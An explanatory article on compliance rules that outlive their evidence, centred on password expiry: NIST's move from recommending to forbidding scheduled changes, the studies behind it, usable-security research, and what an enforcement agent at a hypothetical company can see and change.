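# When autonomous agents enforce compliance rules that evidence no longer supports

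## What does it mean for a compliance rule to outlive its evidence?

A compliance rule is a requirement that an organisation must show it meets, whether it comes from a law, a contract, an outside standard or the organisation's own policy. Most such rules rest on a claim about the world, such as that regular password changes keep intruders out or that yearly training stops staff from clicking on fraudulent links. Sometimes researchers test the claim and it fails, but the rule stays. An outdated rule is a compliance rule still in force although the best available evidence no longer supports it. Organisations have always had outdated rules, but they increasingly hand the checking and enforcing to agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision.

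A hypothetical company of 2,000 people has a password policy, dating from 2015, that requires every employee to choose a new password every 90 days. The policy cites as its basis "NIST SP 800-63", the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The security department has an agent enforce the policy. The agent keeps the expiry setting at 90 days on the company's servers and cloud accounts, warns people before their passwords expire, locks out those who ignore the warnings, and files the records that the company shows its auditors. Because the agent applies the rule to every employee, it forces about 8,000 password changes a year.

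NIST has since changed its guidance. In the current edition of *Digital Identity Guidelines*, Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) write that operators of password systems "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically". In NIST's usage, "SHALL NOT" is binding on anyone who wants to conform, whereas the previous edition's "SHOULD NOT" only discouraged the practice. Operators must still force a change when there is evidence of compromise. The company's agent is therefore following its instructions exactly while enforcing a rule that the policy's own source now forbids.

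An agent's principals are the people and organisations whose instructions it should act on. Here they are the company and its head of security, who owns the policy. NIST is not a principal, so a new edition of its guidelines is not an order to the agent. It is not an order to a private company either, because organisations outside government use the guidelines voluntarily.

### From standard to setting

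Several steps lie between a standard and a locked account. A control is a measure that a compliance rule requires. NIST's glossary entry *security control* describes it as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects information and meets a defined set of security requirements. An audit checks whether the organisation has the controls its rules require. Auditors usually don't run those controls themselves, and they work from evidence such as exported settings, logs and screenshots.

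The US defence department's password expiry rule is a good example because each step behind it is public. The rule is based on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls. The catalogue's fourth revision, which CSF Tools' *IA-5(1): Password-Based Authentication* reproduces, required organisations to enforce a maximum password lifetime but let each one set the number. The defence department chose 60 days. STIG Viewer's *Operating systems must enforce a 60-day maximum password lifetime restriction* (2025) gives the resulting requirement and the reason for it: "Any password, no matter how complex, can eventually be cracked".

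On a Windows machine, the rule is a single number, the maximum password age. Microsoft's *Maximum password age* says administrators can set it to anything from 1 to 999 days, or to 0 for passwords that never expire. For the newest server version, Stigaview's *Windows Server 2025 maximum password age must be configured to 60 days* instructs inspectors to export the security settings to a file and find the line for password age. A value of 0 or above 60 is a "finding", the auditor's word for a failure. Tenable's *1.52 WN22-AC-000050* lists the same rule for the 2022 server as a scanner check, and the scanner's output can go straight into the audit file.

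Each step loses information. The standard has a date, definitions and an argument. The policy keeps a number and a citation, the setting keeps only the number, and the audit evidence records a pass or a fail against it. Someone who reads "60" in the exported file can't tell whether NIST still recommends a limit.

NIST's catalogue no longer requires a password lifetime limit. The fifth revision of the same control, reproduced in Aerospace Corporation's *IA-5(1)*, has no lifetime clause. The defence requirement of 60 days remains, and STIG Viewer shows it in a guide dated 22 September 2025, about two months after NIST's outright ban. With its original clause gone, the 60-day limit is now filed under CCI-004066, which, according to Tenable's *CCI-004066*, covers which kinds of character a password must mix, not password age. NIST's own material is also inconsistent. Tenable's *CCI-000199* lists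 a NIST baseline for an older Apple operating system that applies the fifth revision but still sets a 60-day limit.

Commercial copies spread the problem. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers ready-made checks for FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. AWS's *Operational Best Practices for FedRAMP(Low)* describes a password policy that meets or exceeds NIST SP 800-63, but then suggests a 90-day maximum age and mandatory capitals, digits and symbols. FedRAMP's own text for that level, in ATO Pathways' *IA-5.1*, requires compliance with SP 800-63B and rules out forced rotation. AWS calls its checks sample templates and tells customers to substitute values from their own policies, but a busy customer may well not do so. Spectral's *Ensure IAM password policy expires passwords within 90 days or less* lists a single 90-day check under more than twenty frameworks,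 including the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue, which does not contain the lifetime clause.

Compliance checks can also keep enforcing old numbers because they cite old versions of a standard. AWS currently runs a check for customers that fails any account whose passwords last longer than 90 days, based on a recommendation from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes configuration benchmarks. The only CIS benchmark listed for this check is version 1.2.0. The neighbouring check on password length lists versions up to 5.0.0, which suggests that CIS dropped the expiry advice somewhere in between. The 90-day check also cites the current payment card industry standard, so it doesn't rely on the old benchmark alone.

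Periodic review can leave outdated rules in place. The University of Florida's *Authentication Management* policy sets a maximum password age of 365 days, even though it cites NIST's 2017 guidelines, which advised against scheduled changes. Reviewers examined the policy on 17 December 2025 and changed nothing. In October 2024, the University of Louisville revised its *Passwords* (2007) policy to match NIST and dropped scheduled expiry, except where a regulation or contract requires it. But it still requires a capital, a lower-case letter, a digit and a special character, a kind of rule NIST also rejects. Outdated rules may persist longest in people's beliefs. Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, asked NIST for plainer wording because many security professionals he knew still thought it recommended expiry. His account is only one person's experience, but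 it is consistent with these policies.

### In force, supported, fitting

Asking whether the 90-day rule is "valid" combines three separate questions: whether it is in force, whether evidence supports it, and whether it fits the case at hand.

Whether a rule is in force depends on who has authority over the organisation, so the same control can be compulsory in one organisation and forbidden in another. The company's policy binds its staff until the head of security changes it, whatever NIST publishes. NIST's guidelines do not apply to US national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve, so a defence contractor's customer may still require password changes every 60 days. By contrast, a White House memorandum of January 2022, quoted in Willison (2022), required civilian agencies to remove regular password rotation from all systems within a year.

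Evidence supports or weakens a general claim, regardless of who signed the policy. Here, the claim is that forcing people to change passwords on a schedule, with no sign of compromise, makes accounts safer. Fit is about whether the rule suits a particular account on a particular day.

Suppose four people share the administrator password for the company's payroll server. One of them left last week, and today is day 90, when the rule requires a new password. The rule is still in force, though evidence does not support it as a general practice. Changing the password today is still right, because a former employee knows it. (Florida and Louisville both require a change when someone who knows a shared password leaves.) An agent that skipped the change because "rotation does not work" would leave the payroll server open to that former employee.

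A rule can also be in force and well supported by evidence when a machine cannot meet it. Temoshok and colleagues require at least 15 characters for a password that is a user's only means of logging in, and the company might sensibly adopt that rule, but an old warehouse controller may accept no more than eight. Organisations deal with such cases through exceptions, which are authorised departures from a rule in a particular case. They often attach a compensating control, a different measure accepted in place of the required one. The University of Louisville suggests closer monitoring, restricted access or physical security as compensating controls.

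### How a rule loses its support

Public health researchers use the term "de-implementation" for ending practices that should stop. McKay and colleagues, in *Letting go*, give three grounds for it: the practice is ineffective or harmful, something else is more effective or efficient, or the practice is no longer needed. Community Psychology's *Letting Go* gives examples such as 1950s advice on how to lay infants down to sleep, which research on sudden infant death overturned, and disaster relief after the recovery is complete. For security rules, it helps to separate harmful rules from merely useless ones and to add a category for rules that nobody ever tested.

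If a rule does harm, enforcing it more diligently does more harm. Officials say that periodic password expiry is such a rule. Willison quotes a White House memorandum stating that rotation and special-character rules lead to weaker passwords in real use, and Hickford quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that regular changing "harms rather than improves security". The reliability of these official conclusions depends on the studies behind them.

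A rule that does nothing wastes time and money but leaves security unchanged. A contract would come close to this if it required billions of entries in a blocklist, the list of common or stolen passwords that a system refuses to accept. Temoshok and colleagues require a blocklist but see little extra benefit in an enormous one, because the system already limits how many guesses an attacker can make. They base this on how guessing attacks work, not on a field trial, and for a rule of this kind that may be enough.

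Some rules have never been tested. The defence department limits a password's life to 60 days, AWS suggests 90 and the University of Florida allows 365. The defence department argues that any password can eventually be cracked, which is a reason for some limit but supports 30 or 600 days as well as it supports 60. Strictly speaking, an untested rule cannot outlive its evidence, because it never had any. The lack of a study is a good reason to test the rule, but a much weaker reason to stop enforcing it.

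Finally, conditions may change around a rule that once made sense. Scheduled password expiry was more useful when a password was the only barrier. With multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, a stolen password alone does not open the account. Some universities write this condition into the rule. Florida International University's *Password & Account Management Standard* sets no expiry for systems with multi-factor login and requires a yearly change for those without. UNC Charlotte's *Standard for Account Passwords* is stricter. Without the second factor, employees must by default change their password every 90 days and students every 180. NIST bans scheduled expiry in both cases, and makes up for a missing second factor by asking for at least 15 characters instead of eight. A rule whose conditions have changed still differs from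 a harmful one because the conditions can change back. If someone switches off the second factor, the old argument for the rule applies again, however strong or weak it was.

### What the agent's job lets it see and change

"Enforcing a rule" can mean several jobs, and what an agent could do about an outdated rule depends heavily on which job it has.

| Job | What the agent sees | What it can change |
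|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a setting | The required value and the live value | The live setting, and so what users must do |
| Collecting audit evidence | Settings, logs and tickets | The file that auditors receive |
| Judging compliance | The evidence and the written policy | The verdict |
| Advising on policy | The policy, the standards behind it, the research | A recommendation, which people adopt or reject |

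Enforcement requires the least understanding and has the most immediate effect. Ordinary software already enforces rules. Turbot, for example, sells a package of ten password settings for AWS accounts that keeps the maximum password age at 90 days. An agent doing the same job restores that value whenever an administrator changes it. The agent doesn't need access to the reasons for the policy and usually doesn't have it.

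An agent that collects evidence may not control any settings, but it decides what auditors read, including whether the file mentions that the policy's source has changed.

An agent's judgment of compliance depends on the standard it applies. AWS's *iam-password-policy* rule uses a 90-day maximum password age by default and marks an account without expiry as non-compliant. One of the checks that AWS builds on that rule has no default for password age and ignores it unless the customer supplies a number from 1 to 90. The same account can therefore fail one check and pass the other. Language models let agents compare more. Writing for ISACA, a professional association for auditors, Ashwathama Rajendran (2026) describes agents that read a company's written policy, compare it with the controls actually running, and report deviations almost at once, across every system instead of a sample of 25.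 If an administrator at the 2,000-person company read the new NIST guidelines and turned expiry off, such an agent would correctly report a deviation, because it would still be checking against the written policy.

Only the adviser works with the standard itself. It can look up which edition the policy cites, notice that the standard now forbids what the policy requires, and draft an amendment, but it cannot put the amendment into effect. Rajendran would leave subjective judgements to people and the interpretation of legal commitments to the legal department.

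One agent can do several of these jobs. The company's agent both enforces the setting and collects the evidence, so it compares a required value of 90 with a live value of 90 and records a pass. Its underlying model may well have learned about NIST's new position in training, but neither task requires that knowledge.

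## Why did NIST reverse its password rules?

Burr, Dodson and Polk published the first edition of SP 800-63, *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, in June 2004. Bill Burr, a NIST manager, wrote its Appendix A, a few pages on how hard passwords are to guess. Federal agencies, universities and large companies took their password rules from it. Burr had retired by 2017, when NIST withdrew most of those rules. He told the Wall Street Journal, "Much of what I did I now regret" (McMillan, *The Man Who Wrote Those Password Rules Has a New Tip*, 2017).

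Burr wanted to work from real passwords, but when he asked NIST's own administrators to show him the ones on their network, they refused on privacy grounds. He was also under pressure to publish quickly, so he relied heavily on a white paper from the mid-1980s. In the appendix, Burr and colleagues told readers that "we do not have much data" on what people choose under particular rules, and warned against treating their figures as more than a very rough rule of thumb.

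### What the first edition said

The appendix measures passwords by their entropy, which here means the uncertainty in a password's value, counted in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. A password of *l* characters picked at random from an alphabet of *b* characters has an entropy of log₂(*b*^*l*). Eight random characters from the 94 on a standard keyboard give about 52 bits.

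People don't choose passwords at random, so Burr borrowed from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had estimated how predictable each letter of English text is from the letters before it. The first character of a user's password counts for 4 bits, the next seven for 2 bits each, the ninth to the twentieth for 1.5 each, and any after that for 1 each. A composition rule, which forces people to mix capitals with digits or symbols, adds 6 bits. Checking the password against a large dictionary adds up to 6 more. An eight-character password therefore scores 18 bits on its own and up to 30 with both additions. Even at 30 bits, it is millions of times easier to guess than eight random characters.

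Burr and colleagues foresaw much of what went wrong. They expected people to meet composition rules "in the simplest and most predictable manner", with a capital at the start and a symbol at the end. They also thought rules demanding random-looking passwords would backfire, because people would write them down and stick them to their monitors. They still credited composition rules with 6 bits of entropy, but called the benefit "probably modest".

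Later summaries of the first edition are unreliable on password expiry. Reilly (2017), in the Fortune article *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong*, wrote that the appendix recommended a change every 90 days. Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions*, write that every edition before 2017 recommended regular expiry, which is wrong for at least the first edition. The appendix, which NIST reissued in 2006 without listing any change to it, recommends no schedule. Periodic changes appear only in two worked examples, one with a change every two years and the other every ten.

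Password lifetime mattered in those examples because it limited how many guesses an attacker could make. For the higher of the two security levels at which a password alone was enough, the attacker's chance of guessing it had to stay below 1 in 16,384 over the password's whole life. A 30-bit password has 2³⁰ possibilities, so the limit is 2³⁰ ÷ 2¹⁴, or 65,536, guesses. A system that locks an account for 24 hours after six failures allows 4,380 guesses in two years. Reaching the limit at that rate would take about thirty years, so on NIST's own arithmetic a 90-day limit on password lifetime was unnecessary. The guideline did require operators at this level to cancel a compromised password within 72 hours of hearing about it.

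The practice of changing passwords regularly is older than the appendix. Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, cites the computer scientist Gene Spafford, who traced it to military mainframes of the 1970s that had no network connection. NIST's requirement for a maximum password lifetime came from its catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, and not from the 2004 guideline, SP 800-63, which doesn't contain a 90-day limit.

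### Online and offline guessing

In an online attack, the attacker submits guesses to the real login page. The system can slow these down or lock the account, so the attacker may get only a handful of tries per account each day. Attackers usually get around this limit by spreading their guesses over many accounts. In an example from Burr and colleagues, one user in 1,000 has chosen one of the two most common passwords. An attacker who tries only those two passwords on 700 accounts has about a 50% chance of getting into at least one.

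An offline attack begins with a stolen password file. Well-run systems store only a hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. The attacker hashes guesses until one matches, with no lockout to limit the number of attempts. At ten billion guesses a second, an attacker could try every eight-character password on a standard keyboard in about a week. Trying every combination of fifteen lower-case letters would take more than 5,000 years, even though such passwords contain no capitals, digits or symbols. Operators can slow the attacker down by choosing a hash function that takes longer to compute. They can also add a different random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, which forces the attacker to work on each account separately.

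Many password thefts involve no guessing. NIST notes in its current appendix on password strength that fraudulent login pages and software that records keystrokes capture a long, complex password as easily as a short one.

Periodic password expiry is supposed to help because it may cut off an attacker who is still guessing the password or shut out one who already has it.

### What people do when a password expires

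People who have to replace the password Summer1 will often choose Summer2. An attacker who has the old password can try the likely variations first. By 2010 researchers had suspected for years that users made these small changes, mostly because users said so in surveys, but nobody had measured how often it happened in a real organisation.

The University of North Carolina made its students and staff change their passwords every three months. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, obtained 51,141 hashed passwords from 10,374 closed accounts there, with 4 to 15 successive passwords per account. People had used these logins for email, payroll and benefits, so they had good reason to take care with their passwords. The researchers cracked 31,075 of the passwords, first with standard cracking tools and then by trying variations on passwords they had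 already found for the same account. For 7,752 accounts, they cracked at least one password that the owner had later replaced.

They then simulated an attacker who has an old password and wants a later one. Their program made small edits to the old password, such as increasing a digit, doubling a symbol, capitalizing a letter or moving a block of characters to the other end. They used four fifths of the accounts to train the program on which edits to try first, then tested it on the remaining fifth.

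In an offline attack, the program found the later password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. In an online attack, where only a few guesses are possible, trying a list of fifty common edits broke 13% of accounts within five guesses and 18% within ten. The paper's better-known figure of 17% is the share of accounts broken by a single edit from that list, after fewer than five guesses on average. People were also consistent, and among accounts whose owners had already made one change of this kind, the program found a later password in 63%.

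Stronger passwords were not consistently harder to break. Zhang and colleagues ranked the accounts by NIST's entropy score and divided them into five equal groups. The program broke 54% of the weakest group, 22% of the next, and between 40% and 44% of each of the three strongest. The researchers suggest that people who have worked hard on one good password are reluctant to do it again, though they say this needs more testing. The university also required a digit and a symbol in every password, which gave everyone something easy to change.

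The 41% leaves out about a quarter of the accounts, mostly ones in which the researchers had cracked no passwords. If none of those accounts could have been broken into, the share for the whole university would be about 31%. On the other hand, the "later" password was often several changes after the old one, which should have made it harder to find. A bigger limitation is that Zhang and colleagues had no similar data from a system without expiry, so they could not tell whether expiry made people choose weaker passwords in the first place. They measured how often a change fails to shut out someone who has the old password, and in more than half of the accounts they tested, it did shut that person out.

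### The most that expiry can gain

In *Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies*, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015) considered an attacker who is still guessing the password and judged, from a simple probability argument, that the benefit of expiry is minor at best.

Suppose an attacker can try every possible password in exactly one year. If the password never expires, the attacker is certain to succeed within the year. If the user instead picks a new random password every quarter, which is far better than what real users do, the attacker covers a quarter of the possibilities each time and fails with probability 3/4. The chance of failing in all four quarters is (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, so the attacker still has a 68% chance of success. With *k* changes a year, the attacker's chance is 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*k*, which falls towards a limit of 1 − 1/*e*, about 63%, as *k* grows.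 Changing the password every hour would therefore barely improve on changing it every quarter. Adding one random character to the password would cut the attacker's chance from certainty to about 1 in 94, even without expiry.

That is the case most favourable to expiry. If the attacker can search all the possibilities in a week, a quarterly change is useless because the attacker finishes long before the change. If the attacker can cover only 1% of the possibilities in a year, quarterly changes reduce the chance of success from 1% to 0.996%. Expiry makes a noticeable difference only when the time needed to crack a password is close to the time between changes, which may have been common when cracking took months.

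When people choose their own passwords, expiry can even help an attacker guess them. Some passwords are far more popular than others, and each forced change gives the attacker another chance to catch the user with a popular one. In an invented example, the 1,000 most common passwords cover 1% of users and the next 3,000 cover another 0.5%. An attacker with 4,000 guesses then succeeds against 1.5% of users who never change their passwords. If users instead choose afresh four times in the year, the attacker can try the 1,000 most common passwords each time and succeed against about 3.9%. Real users mostly edit their old password instead of choosing afresh, so the effect in practice is probably smaller.

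### Testing the composition rules

NIST's administrators had refused to give Burr password data, but criminals later posted hundreds of millions of stolen passwords online. The largest set used in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies* (Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2010) held more than 32 million passwords from RockYou, a company that made applications for social networks. The researchers split this set into lists of a million, trained their cracking methods on some lists and attacked others, counting how many accounts they cracked with a given number of guesses per account.

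Weir and colleagues tested NIST's entropy score, which was used to estimate an attacker's chance of guessing a password. NIST calculated that chance as the number of guesses divided by 2^*H*, where *H* is the score. A policy that requires nine characters, including a capital, a lower-case letter, a digit and a symbol, scores 25.5 bits, so an attacker who makes about 46,000 guesses should have less than a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. The formula works only if all passwords are equally likely. If they were, the share cracked would rise in a straight line with the number of guesses, but Weir and colleagues found that it did not. They concluded that the score was not a valid measure of how well a policy resists guessing. They also described how users get round such policies, for example by adding "123" to a weak password when three digits are required.

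None of the researchers' lists came from company logins, as they point out, and people may choose passwords more carefully at work. RockYou's passwords also came from many sites with different rules, so someone whose password contained a symbol might have added it by choice, and people who do that may differ from people who add one only because a site requires it.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the rules themselves. According to Apthorpe and colleagues, Komanduri and colleagues (2011) found that requiring a mixture of cases, digits and symbols produced lower-entropy passwords than requiring only that they be longer. This is good evidence for preferring length, but it doesn't show that a composition rule is worse than no rule. It also relies on entropy again, though by then researchers could estimate entropy from passwords people had actually chosen. In *The science of guessing*,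 Bonneau later studied almost 70 million Yahoo users and argued that no realistic sample is large enough to estimate such measures. He proposed measures for partial guessing instead.

Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot also report that enterprises with strict password composition policies appear to fare the same as those without. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but a large benefit should have been visible.

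### From "SHOULD NOT" to "SHALL NOT"

NIST began its rewrite expecting a light edit. "We ended up starting from scratch," Paul Grassi, who led the work, told the Wall Street Journal. In the 2017 edition, NIST said that operators "SHOULD NOT" require periodic password changes or impose composition rules, and that they "SHALL" force a change when there is evidence of compromise. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had published similar advice two years earlier.

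NIST explained its reasons in an FAQ that Apthorpe and colleagues quote. It said that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to change them. They then make predictable edits to the old password, which creates "a false sense of security" if an attacker already has it. To show the problem with requiring certain types of characters, NIST gave the example of a user who would have chosen "password". That user tends to choose "Password1" if the rule requires a capital letter and a number, and "Password1!" if it also requires a symbol.

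NIST claimed that expiry leads people to choose weaker passwords and to make predictable changes to old ones. The second claim has better support because Zhang and colleagues measured these changes directly. The evidence for the first comes largely from what users report, and the reports conflict. In a 2014 survey of US government employees, NIST researchers found that people tended to use less secure methods when they had to create a new password. A 2018 survey by Habib and colleagues found that the replacements were usually about as secure as the originals. On this evidence, periodic expiry does little for security and may do some harm. Even if it does no harm, the benefit is too small to justify the time and effort it takes from users.

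The next revision took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 public comments, according to NIST. Temoshok and colleagues issued drafts in December 2022 and August 2024 and the final text on 31 July 2025. The revision changed both "SHOULD NOT"s to "SHALL NOT"s. No decisive new experiment seems to have prompted the stronger wording. Apthorpe and colleagues review two studies of password expiry from after 2017: Habib's survey and a study of how German companies responded to a similar change in official advice. Neither compared break-ins with and without expiry.

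| Edition | Scheduled changes | Composition rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | No schedule recommended; two examples use 2 and 10 years | Credited with 6 bits of entropy |
| 2017 | SHOULD NOT require | SHOULD NOT impose |
| 2025 | SHALL NOT require | SHALL NOT impose |

The 2025 edition replaces the old rules with a set of others. Temoshok and colleagues require operators to do the following:

- Require at least 15 characters if the password is the only factor, and at least eight if it is used only together with a second factor.
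- Compare every new password with a blocklist of common, expected or compromised ones. The comparison covers the whole password, not words inside it. If the password is on the list, the user must choose another, and the system must give the reason.
- Force a change if there is evidence that the password has been compromised.
- Limit the number of failed login attempts.
- Store passwords salted and hashed.
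- Allow password managers, the programs that generate and remember passwords for people.

They also recommend accepting passwords of at least 64 characters, including spaces, so that people can use whole phrases.

US federal agencies must follow these requirements, except in their national security systems. For everyone else they are voluntary unless a contract imposes them. The requirements apply to the operators of login systems, and users can still change their passwords whenever they like.

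### What remains of the case for expiry

The best argument for password expiry is that it can cut off a thief nobody has noticed. If passwords are changed only on evidence of compromise, a careful thief who leaves none could read an executive's email for years. Zhang and colleagues, who are critics of expiry, call the general argument "unquestionably sound" but object that nobody had measured how much a password change hinders an attacker.

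Their own figures allow a rough test. With a 90-day limit, a thief who takes a password at a random moment has it for an average of 45 days before it expires. That is long enough to copy a mailbox, steal files or set up another way in. After the change, the thief can try obvious edits to the old password, and ten guesses would get back into about 18% of accounts like those at North Carolina. The other 82% would be safe from this method, but a thief with keystroke-recording software on the victim's computer will collect the new password as well.

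So expiry gives some protection against a patient thief with no other way in. A second factor gives more, because it can stop the stolen password from working on the first day. The case for expiry is strongest where there is no second factor and nobody watches for suspicious logins. An organisation in that position would do better to fix those two things, but until it does, dropping expiry leaves it slightly less protected. The blocklist only partly makes up for this, since NIST requires the comparison only when someone sets or changes a password. A password that was safe in January and appears in a stolen list in June will stay in use unless someone checks for it.

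When someone who knows a shared password leaves, as in the payroll server's case, the right time to change it is that day. Shared accounts are the other common argument for changing passwords on a schedule, but a 90-day schedule would leave the former employee with access for 45 days on average. If the team then moves from Payroll7 to Payroll8, the former employee will probably guess the new password. A schedule is useful here only if an organisation doesn't keep track of who knows which passwords, and even then the new password has to be unrelated to the old one.

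### Why machine keys are different

NIST's ban on making users change passwords doesn't apply to secrets that no person chooses or remembers, such as the long random key a payroll program may use to log in to a database, or the one a website may use to call a payment service. Security teams often replace these keys on a schedule too, and call it "rotation", the same word they use for passwords. But Temoshok and colleagues define a password as a secret that a user is meant to choose and then memorise or record. They list the long-term secrets built into physical login devices as a separate type.

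The research doesn't apply to machine-generated keys either. The attack in the North Carolina study works because the new password resembles the old one, so an attacker can guess it by editing the old one. If a program generates each key at random, the old key gives no information about the new one. Because the program creates the keys, people also don't get tired of inventing them or write them on notes. Replacing a stolen key therefore locks the thief out, unless the thief can also access the place where the new key is stored.

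Replacing machine keys regularly limits how long a forgotten copy works. Keys get copied into program code, log files, backups and the laptops of people who have since left, often without anyone noticing. Replacement isn't needed to prevent guessing, because a random key of 32 letters and digits has about 190 bits of entropy, and no attacker will cover a meaningful fraction of the possibilities. The 2004 guideline already limited the life of machine-generated secrets. It set no schedule for changing passwords, but it called for the one-time codes from login devices to last only minutes, "the shorter the better".

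This argument rests on how keys work, and the password experiments neither support nor undermine it. Rotation also has drawbacks, such as an outage when someone replaces a key and one program still has the old one. How often to replace keys, if at all, is a separate question that needs its own evidence. If an agent learned that "NIST now forbids rotation" and turned it off for database keys, it would be applying a finding about people's password habits to keys that nobody chose.

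Many programs log in with a password that an administrator made up years ago and edits slightly when the policy requires a change. Although these accounts belong to machines, their passwords have all the weaknesses of the ones people choose for their own accounts. The best remedy is to have a program generate the next password at random.

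## What has research found about the people who must follow security rules?

The passwords that Zhang and colleagues cracked show what people do when a password expires, but not why they do it or how the rule burdens them. Usable-security research, the study of how people live with security measures, examines both questions. Its usual starting point is *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999), which challenged the common view that people break password rules because they are careless.

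Adams and Sasse collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half of them from a technology company, and interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm. In the slides for *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse says the work began with the rising cost of password resets at BT, the British telecoms company.

Half of the respondents said they wrote passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. One employee said he had to write his password down because the system made him change it every month. Half also used linked passwords such as name1, name2 and name3. Attackers can exploit this habit, as the North Carolina experiment later showed. It also doesn't help people remember, because similar items interfere with one another in memory, so people ended up writing these passwords down too.

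Some of the trouble came from ignorance. One employee thought his wife's maiden name was a safe password because strangers were unlikely to guess it. Security departments told staff very little about how attacks work, on the military principle that people should know only what they need to. Adams and Sasse describe a "vicious circle" in which uninformed staff get round the rules, and the security department concludes that users can't be trusted and brings in stricter rules, which take more effort and provoke more evasion. Staff at the construction firm, who could see the threats for themselves, took very good care of their own passwords. But one interviewee acted in bad faith, using colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that the colleagues would be blamed if something went wrong.

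### What a strict policy costs at work

For *The True Cost of Unusable Password Policies*, Inglesant and Sasse (2010) asked 32 staff at a university and a financial company to record every password they used during a working week. The entries covered 196 passwords, and the researchers then interviewed each person about them.

Both organisations forced regular password changes, but the university restricted the choice of new password much more. Its staff needed a new password of seven or eight characters every four months, and the system refused anything similar to their previous twelve. The financial company required a change every 90 days but refused only exact repeats of the last nine. The university's rule blocked the predictable edits that make expiry ineffective, but nine of its 15 participants wrote their main password down instead, at least for the first few days. None of the 17 participants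 at the company did, because they could make a small change to a password they already knew.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because 12 of the 17 participants from the company worked on its security team. Of the other five, at least three described very weak passwords, such as the name of an object on the desk with a number added.

A university employee who forgot a password had to contact the helpdesk and then wait up to two hours for the new one to reach every system. One participant kept putting off a required change for fear of being locked out again. Passwords the policy didn't cover got little attention. Staff at both organisations protected shared files, some of them sensitive, with passwords they made up on the spot. One-off passwords, such as the name on a passing truck, were emailed to the recipient.

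Developers who build login systems still come across outdated advice to require regular password changes. Klemmer, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *Make Them Change it Every Week!*, had 18 professional web developers search for guidance on login systems, then used the developers' search terms to find more. The researchers judged 18% of the advice they collected to be debatable, including the calls for regular password changes.

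### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the effort and benefit to themselves against what they thought the organisation stood to gain or lose. The researchers concluded that people comply up to a certain point, after which compliance falls off. They called this limited willingness the compliance budget and argued that organisations should manage it as they manage money.

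A rule that does nothing for security can therefore still weaken it. Suppose a payroll clerk at the 2,000-person company spends fifteen minutes one morning on a forced password change and a lockout. That afternoon, the clerk gets an odd email asking to change a supplier's bank details. Checking it would take a few minutes, but the clerk is behind and has had enough of security for one day. The expiry rule has used up effort the clerk needed to follow a more useful rule. The limit varies because the burdens weigh differently on different people and at different times, according to the summary of Sasse's work in Pelican Crossing's *Human factors* (2009).

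Seventeen interviews are enough to show that some employees think this way, but not to measure the budget or establish whether dropping one rule makes people follow another more carefully. A company could test this by ending password expiry for a random half of its staff and comparing how often each half reports suspicious emails.

Adams and Sasse offer a somewhat different explanation. They found that having to get round one rule lowers people's regard for security arrangements in general. If so, even a pointless rule that takes no time to follow does damage, because it teaches staff that the security department's demands needn't make sense. Such a rule would be harmless if effort were the only problem. Effort and lost respect may well both matter, but the interviews can't separate their effects.

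### Herley's cost argument

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, argued that people who reject security advice usually choose sensibly. Following the advice takes everyone effort every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise fall victim. If a fraction *p* of users falls victim to an attack each year and each victim suffers harm *H*, the average yearly harm per user is *p* × *H*. Advice that lowers the risk by Δ*p* prevents Δ*p* × *H* of harm per user, so it is worth following only if the effort it takes each year is worth less than that.

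If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours sorting it out, the average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. A precaution that takes each user more than a second a day wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

Herley applied this to phishing, the use of fake emails and websites to trick people into giving away passwords or money. He took an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and again assumed that each victim lost ten hours, which averages 2.22 minutes per user. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. Herley valued people's time at twice the US minimum wage, so a minute a day from 180 million online adults would cost $15.9 billion a year. He estimated that phishing itself cost $60 million a year in direct losses and $96 million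 in victims' time.

Banks usually refunded the stolen money, so a customer who took more care was mostly protecting the bank.

Herley accepted that strong passwords and even frequent password changes have some benefit, and he noted that his paper was not meant to encourage people to ignore security policies. He also admitted that nobody knew how many accounts were broken into because a password was weak, old or written down. In Microsoft's *A Fresh Perspective on Internet Security*, he said of strong passwords, "What's unclear is whether the benefit is greater or less than the cost."

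His argument works better against new advice than against advice people already follow. Further precautions can't save more than is currently lost, but losses may be low partly because people already take precautions. If everyone stopped, *p* could rise. An organisation that wants to drop a rule therefore needs evidence about that rule, such as the evidence on password expiry, and can't rely on a low number of victims.

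Herley also says that users understand the real risks better than the experts who lecture them. The employee who trusted his wife's maiden name is a counterexample. People may be right to reject much of the advice they receive and still be bad at telling which parts to keep.

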